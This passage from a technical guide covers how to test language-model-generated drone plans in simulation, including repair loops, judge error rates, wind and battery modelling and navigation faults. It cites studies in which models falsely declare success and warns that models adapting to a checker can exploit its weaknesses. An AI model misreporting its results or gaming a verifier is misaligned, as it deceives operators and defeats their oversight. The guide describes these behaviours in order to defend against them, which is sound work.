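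In one task, a model had to roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction, move the drone 1 m that way and land. Models from five providers tried this on two aircraft, and all ten combinations eventually succeeded, after twenty attempts in total. The repeat attempts are not among the 27 scored flights. Someone beside the cage could see that the drone moved in the right direction, but the distance came from the autopilot's position estimate. That estimate could be wrong by about 1 m, so it could not confirm that the drone had moved 1 m. A simulator would have recorded the drone's exact position, which would have shown whether it moved the full distance.

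The real flights also show that the wording of a request can decide whether a flight passes. In nine flights with a timed hold, no hold was within two seconds of the requested length. But five of those requests asked for "at least" a certain time, and all five drones held long enough, so those flights did what the operator asked even though they fail a two-second tolerance.

### A procedure for judging a rehearsal

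1. Settle the request with the operator before asking for a plan. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, distinguish vague requests, which lack a detail, from ambiguous ones, which have more than one reasonable meaning. "Three heights" is vague, and "15 m away" is ambiguous. Their software detects such problems with about 91% accuracy and asks the user about them, but it can miss some, so a person should still read the request. Only the operator can say whether 15 m means from the wall or from the centre.
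2. Write the criteria before the model generates a candidate. Include the purpose of the flight as well as its safety limits, so that a drone that stays on the pad fails. Store the criteria where the model cannot change them.
3. Test the oracle on a few flights with known verdicts. At least one should be good, and each of the others should break a different criterion.
4. Score the flight from records that the model cannot edit. For the tower, these are the simulator's exact positions, the autopilot's log and the picture files. Save the model's own report for comparison, because a false report of success may reveal a misleading message from the software.
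5. Use a script for everything measurable, and record the margin for each criterion as well as the verdict. A person can look at the three pictures in less time than it would take to test a vision model properly.
6. Send unclear cases to a person. If the answer changes a criterion, apply the new version to every candidate, including those that have already passed.

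## Letting the model repair its plan from simulator feedback

When a plan fails in simulation, the operator can send the result back to the language model and ask for a better one. This repair loop usually raises the share of missions that succeed, and software can run it without a person. But every extra attempt also gives a bad plan another chance to pass by mistake.

### One repair, step by step

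The tower plan with photo points 120 degrees apart shows how the loop works:

1. The model generates the plan, with each photo point 15 m from the tower's centre.
2. The simulated drone flies it.
3. The test oracle describes the deviation: between the first two photo points, the drone passes 7.5 m from the tower's centre, and the limit is 10 m.
4. Software returns this description to the model, with the request and the old plan.
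5. The model writes a new plan. Suppose it moves all three points out to 21 m, so that the drone passes the tower at 10.5 m.
6. The new plan goes through every check again, starting with the program checks.

The repaired plan keeps the drone clear of the tower, but the drone now takes its photographs from 21 m instead of the required 15 m. A loop that rechecked only the clearance would accept this plan. If the loop reruns every check and reports the wrong photo distance, the model might place the three points one above another on the same side of the tower, which meets both requirements.

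The loop stops when a plan passes or after a set number of attempts. After the last failed check, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues published for their drone system asks the model for one more program and returns it without flying it in simulation. They say a person should step in at this point, so anyone who copies the algorithm needs to add that step.

### What to send back

| Feedback | What the model would receive for the tower plan | Main weakness |
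|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Failed" | The model has to guess what to change |
| Raw coordinates | A list of positions and headings | The model has to work out the geometry |
| Worded account | "The drone moves 26 m to the second photo point" | Leaves out anything the wording doesn't cover |
| Diagnosis | "The leg to the second photo point passes 7.5 m from the tower; the limit is 10 m" | A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair |

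Wang and colleagues compared two ways of describing a simulated flight to a judge model. One version gave the judge the changes in position and heading as numbers. In the other, ordinary software first turned the numbers into sentences such as "Move 5 meters East while facing North". In both versions, the judge then wrote an explanation for the model that wrote the code, for example that action 12 went west instead of east.

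The version with sentences, described earlier, raised success on Wang and colleagues' 20 harder tasks from 66.7% to 85%. The version with numbers reached only 73.3%, averaged over three repeats of each task. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to language models' weakness at numerical reasoning. They used o3-mini, so the advantage of sentences may be smaller with current models.

Their descriptions would not have revealed the fault in the tower plan, because the software reports the drone's position only after each action and omits a close approach in the middle of a leg. A script has to measure the clearance and add it to the feedback.

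A diagnosis goes further by identifying the faulty step. When a program fails in AeroEval, Astu and colleagues return a record of the check that failed, the outcome, the requirement it broke, the evidence and a suggested correction. But the flight data may not contain enough evidence for a diagnosis. For example, a photograph could miss the tower because of the drone's position, its heading or the camera angle.

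In *Fly-by-Code*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) let the model gather the missing evidence itself. Their simulated drone has an arm and does jobs such as putting tools in a basket. After each attempt, the model writes a separate program to find out what happened. In one case, the original program reported that both tools were in place, but the diagnostic program flew the camera to look, and the images showed both near the floor.

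They tested three kinds of feedback with Claude Opus 5, which could revise each program up to ten times:

| Feedback | Successes in 60 trials | False declarations of success |
|---|---|---|
| Program messages and the final camera image | 19 | 25 |
| The same, plus a record of each command and images from along the way | 29 | 19 |
| Program messages, the final image and a diagnostic program | 45 | 5 |

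More data alone did not reliably have the same effect. On a cabinet-opening task, models given full videos and logs but no diagnostic stage succeeded in 20% to 50% of trials, at most half the rate with diagnosis. Raw data did help one of the newer models on another task.

To diagnose the missing tower, a program could hover the simulated drone at the same point and take pictures at several camera angles. Such experiments belong in the simulator, since Lee and colleagues ran theirs only there and warn that their method does not make them safe on a real aircraft.

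### Predicting the flight without a simulator

Simulators take effort to set up, and long missions can take a long time to simulate. Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025) therefore tried replacing the simulator with a language model in *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*. The model receives the program's text, definitions of the drone's functions, rules about coordinates and headings, and worked examples. It describes the flight the program should produce. A judge compares this description with the request, and the repair loop continues as before.

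They used the same 20 tasks and flew the final programs on a PX4 drone in Gazebo. The success rates were:

| Source of feedback | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews the code directly | 55% | 25% |
| Simulator, with numbers | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Simulator, with a worded account | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| Text prediction, with no simulator | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Results were far better when a model described the flight before anyone judged it than when a model reviewed the code directly. The other differences are less certain. With o4-mini, the success rates of 86.7% and 93.3% correspond to 52 and 56 successes in 60 runs each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

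The text simulator described 97.5% of flights correctly with o3-mini and 100% with o4-mini, but every program in that test was correct. A repair loop depends on accurate predictions for faulty programs. A model can predict a correct program's flight by recognising what the writer intended, but this doesn't work when a fault makes the flight differ from the intention. The published prompt instructs the model to "infer the intention" of the code, although it also instructs it to follow the code and ignore the comments.

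One of the prompt's examples contains the kind of error a text simulator could make. The code adds 5 m to a coordinate that increases towards the east, but the drone flies west in the accompanying description. This may be only a misprint, but in a physics simulator running that code, the drone would have flown east.

Another test did include faulty programs, but it scored the judge's verdict and explanation instead of the predicted track. With text prediction, the judge correctly assessed 90% of the faulty programs with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini. It did about as well with accounts from a real simulator, at 91.7% and 93.3%. These results suggest that text prediction is useful for finding faults, but they don't show how often the predicted track was wrong.

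Wang and colleagues also used text prediction to prepare programs for eight tasks on a real PX4 quadcopter. The success rates were 87.5% with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini, so about one flight in ten still failed.

The published prompt has no information about obstacles, wind or battery use, and text prediction does not run the autopilot, so text prediction is best used as an early check. A model could find a wrong turn in a long survey before the operator spends an hour simulating it, but a plan that passes this check still needs a simulated flight.

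### When a repair does more harm than good

A judge can reject a good plan, and the model may then break it while trying to fix a fault that isn't there. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* gives a simple condition for when a repair loop helps. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) states it for one step of a task, but it applies equally to one round of repair on a whole plan:

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

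Here p is the chance that the plan is correct before the check, c is the chance that the check catches a wrong plan, and r is the chance that the model then repairs it. f is the chance that the check rejects a correct plan, and b is the chance that the needless repair breaks it. The loop helps if it repairs more plans than it breaks.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for most of these quantities. The study covered ten models that did command-line tasks and checked their own work. The checks caught 61% of wrong solutions, and the models repaired 49% of the errors they caught. About 10% of correct solutions did not pass the checks.

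With those figures, if a model gets half its plans right at first, repair would fix 15% of all plans and could break at most 5%. If the model gets 97% right, repair would fix only 0.9% and could break up to 9.7%. Repair would then break more plans than it fixed if more than about 9% of the needless repairs broke a plan. False alarms therefore become a larger part of the problem as models improve.

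In Wang and colleagues' original study, every program for the 44 easy tasks succeeded without repair, but success fell to 95.5% when the judge used numerical feedback. On the harder tasks, success peaked at about six rounds of repair and then declined slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to agree with criticism and make unnecessary changes to the program.

### Plans fitted to one simulated scene

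Repeated repairs risk fitting the plan to details of the simulated scene that may differ at the real site. Some fitting is useful, since a mission plan is supposed to suit its site.

Suppose a leg comes within 9.6 m of the tower, and the model moves a waypoint until the distance is 10.1 m. The plan now passes the clearance check by only 0.1 m, far less than the likely map error.

If the simulated person in a search mission always stands in the same place, the feedback may reveal where the drone missed them. The model can then add a waypoint there, and the next rehearsal will succeed even if the search pattern still has gaps. Moving the person between rehearsals would expose those gaps.

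In programming competitions, too, a program can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example in which a newly generated input revealed the error.

### How repeated attempts weaken the test

AeroEval's trajectory judge accepted 25% of the bad flights in its expert-labelled test. If a judge with that error rate checks five bad plans, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%.

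| Chance of accepting one bad plan | After 3 bad plans | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 76% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 79% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

The 10% row matches Wang and colleagues' original judge, which missed 10% of the incorrect flight accounts in their test. The last column matches AeroEval's limit on attempts.

The calculation assumes that every plan is bad, that the judge has the same error rate for each one, and that its errors are independent. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true. AeroEval's 25% error rate is also uncertain. Its range of 9% to 53% puts the chance that the judge accepts at least one bad plan in five attempts between 38% and 98%.

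The judge's errors are also related. AeroEval's judge rarely changed its verdict when a flight was repeated, so it would probably reject a revised plan that kept the same obvious fault. In the extreme case where one verdict settles all five, the chance of a false acceptance stays at 25%. But feedback can also increase the risk, because it tells the model what to change to satisfy the judge. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, 2026) warn that a model that adapts to a checker can find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

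Even when some of the attempts are good, a pass on a late attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, because needing many attempts suggests that the mission is hard for the model. Suppose half of all missions are easy, and the model writes a good plan 80% of the time for easy missions and 10% of the time for hard ones. If the judge accepts every good plan and a quarter of bad ones, 23% of the plans it accepts on the first attempt will be bad. On the fifth attempt, 69% will be bad, because nearly all the missions that get that far are hard.

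*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. The study grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker passed one of its answers, and human experts reviewed a sample of the passed answers. The experts judged 28% to be wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. Two language models that reviewed the answers put the last figure at only 13% and 24%, so a second model may not detect how much less reliable a pass becomes after repeated attempts.

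### Limiting the number of attempts

The most direct remedy is to allow fewer attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a larger, hidden set to find faulty programs that had passed. Even if each attempt cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from faulty programs. When a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

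Crashing a drone into a tower costs far more than a set of photographs is worth, so three to five attempts is a reasonable starting limit. The operator should set the limit before the first attempt and count attempts made after a restart toward it, because restarting a five-attempt loop twice would otherwise allow 15 attempts.

The operator can also set an error limit for the whole loop. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the chance of any false acceptance is no more than the sum of the chances at each attempt, even if the errors are related. Over five attempts, a judge with at most a 1% chance of false acceptance at each one therefore keeps the total at or below 5%, provided the 1% limit still holds after the model has adapted to the judge's feedback.

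Hegazy and colleagues offer a way to limit the risk of accepting a bad plan over several attempts. Their method compares a plan's recent judge scores with those from past runs and produces a number that averages at most 1 for bad plans. At most 1% of bad plans can therefore reach 100, so accepting only plans that do keeps the total risk over five attempts within 5%. This holds however the model adapts, provided that the past runs came from the same process.

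Getting enough past runs is difficult. The number can be at most one more than the count of known bad plans from the same round of earlier runs, so reaching 100 requires at least 99 such plans for each round. Few drone operators will have that many. Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and protein design, where collecting many labelled examples is easier.

Repeated flights of one mission can't replace flights of different missions. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a judge whose four false acceptances all came from the same task, and recommends counting tasks instead of runs. The 59 rejected flights needed to show a false-acceptance rate below 5% should therefore come from 59 different missions.

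### Unseen scenes and a separate final judge

The operator should keep some test scenes out of the repair loop. For the tower mission, these could shift the tower 1 m from its mapped position, in a different direction each time, to match the likely map error. For a search mission, they could put the person somewhere else. The operator can look for harder scenes in later tests, but even these simple changes would reveal a plan that depends on one exact layout.

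These scenes remain useful only if the model doesn't learn from them. If a plan fails in one and the operator gives the model the details, the model can fit its next plan to that scene too, so the operator needs a new scene for the final test.

A separate judge should also check the plan that comes out of the loop. If this judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad plans and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the 76% risk from five bad attempts falls to 7.6%. It should judge only one plan, once. If a rejection sends the plan back for more repairs, each new attempt gives this judge another chance to accept a bad plan.

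The model that wrote the plan should not be its final judge. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. After adjusting for each model's general tendency to accept answers, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had produced it. In a five-round repair loop, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start. Between 67% and 96% ended up wrong and accepted, depending on the dataset.

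Jin and colleagues found that hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. They had more success when the model checked one specific visual detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative. For a drone, a script can check many such details, so a different model needs to judge little more than the photographs.

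### When to call a person

A person should take over when the loop reaches its limit or the final judge rejects the plan. Involving someone earlier is also worthwhile if the same failure occurs twice, because the model may be unable to fix the cause. If the request doesn't give the tower's location, for example, more attempts will only produce more guesses.

A correct plan can still fail in simulation. In Ramos Silva and Burke's PX4 trials, a server defect caused 11 correct plans to fail. A repair loop would have prompted the model to rewrite them, possibly replacing good plans with bad ones. The person therefore needs every candidate plan, its flight record and the feedback that followed, to check whether the plan was wrong before asking for another.

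## Testing for wind and battery limits

So far, every candidate has flown in calm air with a full battery. Wind and battery need testing together, because a headwind lengthens the flight and so uses more energy. Common simulators model both crudely. With PX4's default settings, for example, the simulated drone cannot run out of power.

### What simulators model by default

| Simulator | Wind | Battery |
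|---|---|---|
| PX4's SIH | One speed to the north and one to the east, the same everywhere | PX4's own: falls at a set rate to 50% and stays there |
| Gazebo | One wind for the whole world, with fluctuations and noise | Optional: drains under a power load that the user sets |
| ArduPilot's built-in physics | A direction, a speed and a turbulence setting | Voltage and capacity settings |

None of these computes how a building or a water tower changes the wind. Gazebo's *WindEffects Class Reference* describes its wind as "a uniform worldwide model". A user can strengthen or weaken the force in chosen regions, but has to work out where and by how much. By default, ArduPilot weakens the wind near the ground, so a drone flying low may meet weaker wind than the user set.

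The simulators also express wind direction differently. In ArduPilot's *Using Simulation Parameters to Control the Simulation*, a direction of 180 means that the wind blows from the south. SIH's settings give the velocity of the air, so the same wind has a positive northward speed. An operator who confuses the two conventions will test a tailwind instead of a headwind.

The wind in a PX4 and Gazebo simulation may not act on the drone. PX4 supplies a world called "windy" for simulating wind, but two users reported on its forum that they saw no effect. A reply in *Wind Effects in Gazebo* said that the new Gazebo did not yet support wind. A reply in *Unable to simulate wind via make px4_sitl gz_x500_windy* said that the wind does act, but too weakly to see at the default setting. The user in the second thread had looked for drift, but an autopilot that is holding position leans the drone into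 the wind to keep it in place, so the operator should check the drone's tilt instead.

According to PX4's *Simulate Failsafes*, the simulated battery never runs out, and by default its charge stops falling at 50% so that low-battery responses don't interrupt other tests. A simulated drone with the 15% low-battery threshold listed in Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* would therefore never reach it unless the user lowered the minimum with the parameter `SIM_BAT_MIN_PCT`. The user can also change the rate of drain with `SIM_BAT_DRAIN`. But a user in the forum thread *PX4 SITL measure time in the air* noticed that the drain did not depend on thrust or load, so a drone flying into a strong wind would lose charge no faster than one hovering in calm air.

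Gazebo's *Battery* describes a battery model that can run flat, which stops the simulated motors. Its running time is the battery's energy divided by the power load. For the tower drone, that is 70 Wh ÷ 250 W = 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes. The developers list one known issue, which is that power consumption does not change with torque, the turning force on the motors. They also warn that unless the user turns on a particular fix, the battery drains 100 times too fast, which would cut the 17 minutes to about 10 seconds. Draining this battery doesn't test PX4's low-battery failsafe, because PX4 monitors its own simulated battery unless the user replaces it with external readings.

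In *Plane SITL needs realistic power handling*, a user reported that a plane simulated in ArduPilot flew well on only 3 volts, because the thrust depended on the throttle and not on the battery. The report concerns planes, but an operator can check a multicopter for the same problem by lowering the simulated voltage and seeing whether the drone still climbs as strongly.

With any of these simulators, it is safer to take the flight time and speeds from the simulation and calculate the energy separately.

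### Gusts, turbulence and flow around buildings

Engineers who certify large aircraft use two descriptions of rough air, single gusts and continuous turbulence, and drone researchers have borrowed both. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, gives the standard formulas. A single gust rises smoothly to a peak and dies away:

gust speed = (peak ÷ 2) × [1 − cos(2πs ÷ d)]

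Here d is the length of the gust and s is how far into it the drone is. A 20 m gust that peaks at 6 m/s on top of a steady 8 m/s wind passes a hovering drone in 2.5 seconds, and the wind reaches 14 m/s halfway through. SIH accepts new wind settings during a flight, so a short script can reproduce this gust in small steps.

Turbulence is a continuous random variation. Its intensity is the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by the average speed, so an intensity of 10% in an 8 m/s wind means a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s. Intensity alone isn't enough to predict the effect on a drone, because a push that lasts a second moves the drone much further than one that lasts a hundredth of a second. A turbulence spectrum describes how the variation divides between large eddies and small ones. A common choice is the von Kármán spectrum:

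Φ(Ω) = σ² × (2L ÷ π) ÷ [1 + (1.339LΩ)²]^(5/6)

σ is the standard deviation, L is the typical size of the large eddies, and Ω is the spatial frequency, which is higher for smaller eddies. The spectrum is nearly flat for eddies much larger than L and falls steeply for smaller ones. If L is 10 m, a typical large eddy takes 1.25 seconds to pass a hovering drone in an 8 m/s wind, long enough to push it off position. If a simulator instead draws an unrelated random wind speed every few milliseconds, most of the pushes cancel out before the drone moves.

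Wind also gets stronger with height. Over open ground, a usual approximation is:

wind at height z = wind at 10 m × (z ÷ 10)^(1/7)

Weather forecasts normally give wind speed at 10 m above the ground. A forecast of 6.8 m/s therefore means about 8 m/s at the highest photo point, 30 m above the pad.

These formulas don't cover wind around a structure, which may slow down in front of it, speed up at its edges and break into eddies behind it. Predicting that flow requires computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of moving air on a grid.

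### How much realism the wind needs

Zhang and Agrawal built DroneWiS in 2024 to add computational fluid dynamics to drone tests. Before the flight, it computes the wind's speed and direction in every empty cube of its grid. During the flight, it looks up the wind at the drone's position and applies the matching force. In one test, a simulated drone circled a tower on a university campus in a gusty 10 m/s wind. It strayed further from its path on the far side of the tower, where the wind had split around the building. AirSim's standard wind, which is uniform and passes through buildings, produced a smoother path.

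Zhang and Agrawal also recreated a crash reported to the FAA in 2022. A drone had taken off between two buildings, one taller than the other, which sheltered it until it climbed into strong wind and went off course. They found a place with a similar pair of buildings and set the wind to 20 m/s. With DroneWiS, the simulated drone climbed easily at first, then flew chaotically once it reached the rooftops. With AirSim's uniform wind, it drifted along a smooth curve from the start, so the simulation did not reproduce the sheltered climb that makes such a take-off look safe.

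The recreation shows that simulating the wind as uniform can put the danger in the wrong place. Zhang and Agrawal did not compare the computed wind with measurements, so the recreation doesn't show how accurate it was. They say the results need validation in real wind, and they give no crash rates from repeated flights.

Huang's October 2026 study is a reason not to put too much effort into simulating realistic wind. It compared five levels of realism: no wind, single gusts, statistical turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and a detailed CFD simulation of wind over open ground. Huang trained controllers at each level, by trial and error, to hold a simulated drone in a hover, then tested them at all five. Huang also ran the same tests on two fixed-rule controllers, which need no training.

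| | Racing drone, 0.83 kg | Small drone, 27 g |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum thrust compared with weight | 4.17 times | 2.25 times |
| Acceleration caused by an 8 m/s wind | About 0.5 m/s² | About 8 m/s² |
| Crash rate of trained controllers in 8 m/s turbulence | 0–8% | 36–58% |
| Crash rate of the better fixed-rule controller | 0% | 0–10% |

The choice of drone affected crash rates far more than the realism of the wind. On the racing drone, crash rates stayed between 0% and 14% for every combination of training and test wind. Controllers trained on either single gusts or turbulence with vortices and gust fronts crashed in at most 2% of flights in any test. Its motors never reached their thrust limit. Huang concludes that robustness depends on control authority, the spare thrust a drone has for resisting disturbances.

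The crash rates don't fully support Huang's ranking of single gusts as the best training wind for both drones. On the racing drone, controllers trained with vortices and gust fronts had no crashes in the three most realistic winds, while those trained on single gusts crashed once in 50 flights in each of those winds. That difference is too small to rank them. On the 27 g drone in 8 m/s turbulence, controllers trained without any wind had the lowest crash rate, 36%.

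It matters for a rehearsal whether a drone that copes with simple test winds also copes with realistic ones. The racing drone did with its better fixed-rule controller, which had no crashes at any wind level. Its other fixed-rule controller crashed in every windy test, within about 0.2 seconds of starting, because Huang had deliberately kept settings made for the 27 g drone. The wrong parameter file can therefore make a wind test meaningless.

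The two studies are compatible because they tested different conditions. Huang's drones hovered 1 m above open ground in winds of up to 12 m/s, with no buildings, route or battery. None of the five wind conditions included a sheltered take-off like the one in DroneWiS. Both studies took place entirely in simulation, so neither can show how closely a simulated drone's response to wind matches a real one's.

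For a water tower in an open field, steady wind and single gusts are a reasonable test. For a take-off between buildings, the operator could compute the airflow with computational fluid dynamics. An approximation that takes less computation is a script that keeps the simulated wind near zero until the drone reaches roof height, then raises it sharply.

### The tower flight in an 8 m/s wind

The first estimate for the tower mission gave a six-minute flight that used 25 Wh of the 50 Wh available above the reserve. Now suppose that a steady wind blows along the route, and the drone keeps its speed through the air, V, at 10 m/s. If the wind speed is w, the drone's speed over the ground is V − w on one leg and V + w on the other. For a tower at distance D:

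travel time = D ÷ (V − w) + D ÷ (V + w) = 2DV ÷ (V² − w²)

The tailwind never makes up for the headwind, because the drone spends much longer flying against the wind than with it. With 60 seconds of hovering and a constant 250 W, the results are:

| Wind along the route | Travel time | Energy used | Left at landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 300 s | 25 Wh | 45 Wh |
| 4 m/s | 357 s | 29 Wh | 41 Wh |
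| 6 m/s | 469 s | 37 Wh | 33 Wh |
| 7 m/s | 588 s | 45 Wh | 25 Wh |
| 8 m/s | 833 s | 62 Wh | 8 Wh |
| 9 m/s | 1,579 s | 114 Wh | Runs out on the way |

The mission stays within its 50 Wh in winds up to about 7.4 m/s. Above that, the margin disappears quickly, and a forecast error of 1 m/s can determine whether the drone gets back. An 8 m/s wind straight across the route would be much less serious, because the drone would make 6 m/s over the ground in both directions and use 39 Wh.

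The total is the same whether the headwind is on the way out or the way back, but the warning signs are very different. With a headwind on the way out, the drone takes 750 seconds to reach the tower and uses 52 Wh. Anyone watching the battery would see the problem early, and the drone could turn round and fly home with a tailwind.

With a tailwind on the way out, the drone reaches the tower in 83 seconds. After taking its photographs, it has used about 10 Wh, and the battery is still 86% full. But the return needs 52 Wh, so the drone lands with 8 Wh instead of the required 20 Wh reserve. To keep that reserve, it would have had to turn back 1,296 m from the pad, before it reached the tower and with 93% of its charge left.

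### When a battery failsafe acts too late

Many battery failsafes use a fixed threshold. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes one that triggers when voltage or remaining charge falls below a set level. Neither threshold depends on the drone's distance from home or the wind direction.

On the tower drone's battery, Skydio's 15% threshold leaves 10.5 Wh, enough for 151 seconds of flight. In calm air, the drone could cover 1,512 m in that time, just enough to return from the tower. Against an 8 m/s wind, it could cover only 302 m. If a plan kept the drone photographing in that wind until the failsafe sent it home, it would come down about 1,200 m short of the pad.

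On the planned mission, the failsafe's order to return would make no difference, because the drone would already be flying home when the charge fell to 15%.

A better rule compares the remaining energy with the energy needed to get home:

turn back when energy left < power × distance home ÷ (V − headwind) + reserve

At the tower in an 8 m/s headwind, the right-hand side is 52 + 20 = 72 Wh, which is more than a full battery holds, so a check before take-off would reject the mission. This calculation should be done in ordinary code, as should anything else that has a deadline.

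### If the autopilot holds ground speed

These figures assume a constant speed through the air. A multicopter's autopilot usually controls speed over the ground instead, because it steers by position. At 10 m/s over the ground, the trip takes 300 seconds in any wind that the drone can overcome. But in an 8 m/s wind, the drone has to fly through the air at 18 m/s on the upwind leg and 2 m/s on the downwind leg.

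The extra energy then comes from higher power instead of a longer flight. Suppose hovering and the downwind leg still take 250 W. The upwind leg can then draw up to 850 W before the flight uses more than 50 Wh. The power needed to overcome drag grows roughly with the cube of airspeed, so it is about 5.8 times as high at 18 m/s as at 10 m/s. If drag accounted for 100 W of the original 250 W, the upwind leg would need about 730 W and the whole flight about 45 Wh, which is within the limit and less than the 62 Wh at constant airspeed. A drone with more drag could exceed the limit.

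The drone may also be unable to reach 18 m/s, either physically or because of a speed or tilt limit in the autopilot. It then flies at its top airspeed and falls behind schedule. The constant-airspeed formula applies again, with the top airspeed as V and the power measured at that speed.

If the simulated battery drains at a fixed rate, the test will not show the extra energy used in wind. The flight would take six minutes in wind or calm air, so the simulator would report 25 Wh for both. An operator who trusted that number could accept a mission that the real battery cannot complete.

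### Old, cold and heavily loaded batteries

A battery's voltage drops when it delivers current, an effect called voltage sag. The simplest model treats the battery as an ideal source with a small internal resistance:

voltage under load = resting voltage − current × resistance

Intel's *Battery Management System Reference Design* adds two terms for slower chemical effects and lets the model's values change with ageing, temperature and charge. These values also vary between batteries because of manufacturing differences, so figures from another battery are only a rough guide. Gazebo's example uses a resistance of 0.07 ohms, one of a set of values based on the data sheet of one small lithium-ion cell.

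Suppose the tower drone's battery has a resting voltage of 11.1 V partway through the flight and a resistance of 0.03 ohms. To deliver 250 W, it must supply 24 A, which makes its voltage sag to 10.4 V. ArduPilot's instructions give 10.5 V as an example of a low-battery threshold, so the failsafe could trigger while plenty of charge remained. If cold or age doubled the resistance, the voltage would sag to 9.5 V and the battery would waste 41 W as heat, up from 17 W.

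ArduPilot can correct for voltage sag. According to a reply in *How to you specify the voltage sag with BATT_FS_VOLTSRC?*, the autopilot works out the battery's resistance from large changes in throttle and uses it to estimate the voltage without load. A simulated flight tests this correction only if the simulated battery has a realistic resistance.

Ageing and cold can also reduce the energy that a battery delivers. The tower mission needs its flight energy plus 20 Wh in reserve, which sets how much of the original 70 Wh the battery can afford to lose:

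| Wind along the route | Energy needed, with reserve | Loss the mission can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 45 Wh | 36% |
| 6 m/s | 57 Wh | 19% |
| 7 m/s | 65 Wh | 7% |

A drone with a worn battery could therefore fly the mission safely for months and then fail on the first windy day. The operator has to measure the actual battery to know which row still applies.

### A test procedure

1. Measure the drone's power use on a short supervised flight, carrying the mission's camera. Record the power in a hover and at several speeds, on a calm day so that ground speed equals airspeed. Then measure how much energy the battery delivers at the lowest temperature in which it will fly.
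2. Confirm that the simulated wind acts on the drone. Hover in an 8 m/s wind and read the tilt from the flight record. With the same drag and weight as Huang's racing drone, the drone would lean about 3 degrees, which is easy to miss on a screen.
3. Fly the same saved plan in calm air, then with the strongest permitted wind from ahead, from behind and from each side. Use the wind speed expected at the drone's height.
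4. Calculate the energy from the simulator's record. Subtract the wind from the drone's velocity to find its airspeed, look up the measured power for that airspeed, and add up power × time over the flight. Compare the total with the battery's measured energy minus the reserve.
5. Add gusts during the hovers and on the leg that passes closest to the tower, blowing towards the tower. Record the closest approach in each run. Searching over many wind speeds, directions and gust timings can find worse cases than a few hand-picked ones.
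6. Trigger the low-battery failsafe at the tower, with a headwind for the return. In PX4, set `SIM_BAT_MIN_PCT` well below the aircraft's real threshold, and adjust the drain so that the charge falls by 1% about every ten seconds, which matches 250 W from a 70 Wh battery. In *Simulation for Low Battery*, a user got the failsafe to work by lowering the minimum to 30% and raising the warning threshold to 50%. That tests the response, but leaves open whether the aircraft's own threshold would act in time. In ArduPilot, restart the autopilot after each test, because a battery failsafe cannot reset until then.
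7. Set a wind limit for the mission, below the speed at which the energy runs out. For the tower, 6 m/s at flight height would allow for a forecast error of a little over 1 m/s with a new battery. Re-run the plan with the day's forecast before take-off, and cancel the flight if the wind exceeds the limit.

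## Testing for satellite-navigation loss and sensor errors

A drone can hold its position in wind only if its autopilot can estimate accurately where it is. Simulated sensors often make that estimate better than it would be in real flight, so a plan that works in simulated wind may still take the real drone too close to the tower.

### How the autopilot estimates position

PX4 and ArduPilot estimate position with an extended Kalman filter (EKF), which repeatedly predicts the drone's state and corrects the prediction. PX4's filter works roughly like this:

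1. Accelerometers and gyroscopes, together called the inertial measurement unit (IMU), measure acceleration and rotation. The filter uses them to predict the new position, speed and tilt.
2. When a GNSS, compass or barometer reading arrives, the filter compares it with the predicted value.
3. If the difference is far larger than normal errors could explain, the filter rejects the reading.
4. Otherwise, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading.

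In the simplest case, with position in one direction only, the size of the correction is:

share of the difference corrected = p² ÷ (p² + r²)

Here p and r are the standard deviations of the predicted position and the GNSS reading. If p is 1 m and r is 2.5 m, the filter moves its estimate 14% of the way from the prediction to the reading, so a reading 3 m too far north moves the estimate 0.4 m north. If the filter rejects differences above five standard deviations, the cut-off is 5 × √(1² + 2.5²) = 13.5 m. The filter would therefore accept a GNSS error of 10 m, which would gradually move the estimate by nearly 10 m if it lasted.

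The sensors can partly replace one another. If the barometer fails, GNSS can supply the height. If the compass fails, PX4 can work out the heading from GNSS velocity and the IMU, if the drone moves horizontally. But a basic drone has no substitute for GNSS, because neither the compass nor the barometer measures horizontal position. Without GNSS, a constant accelerometer error of 0.02 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.02 × 60² = 36 m after a minute.

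An IMU fault affects every prediction. PX4 can run several filters on different IMUs and switch to the most consistent one, but by default it runs only one. The default protects against an IMU that stops sending data, but not against one whose readings are badly wrong.

### Types of GNSS fault

| Fault | What the receiver reports | Likely response of the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | No position | Stops the mission or lands |
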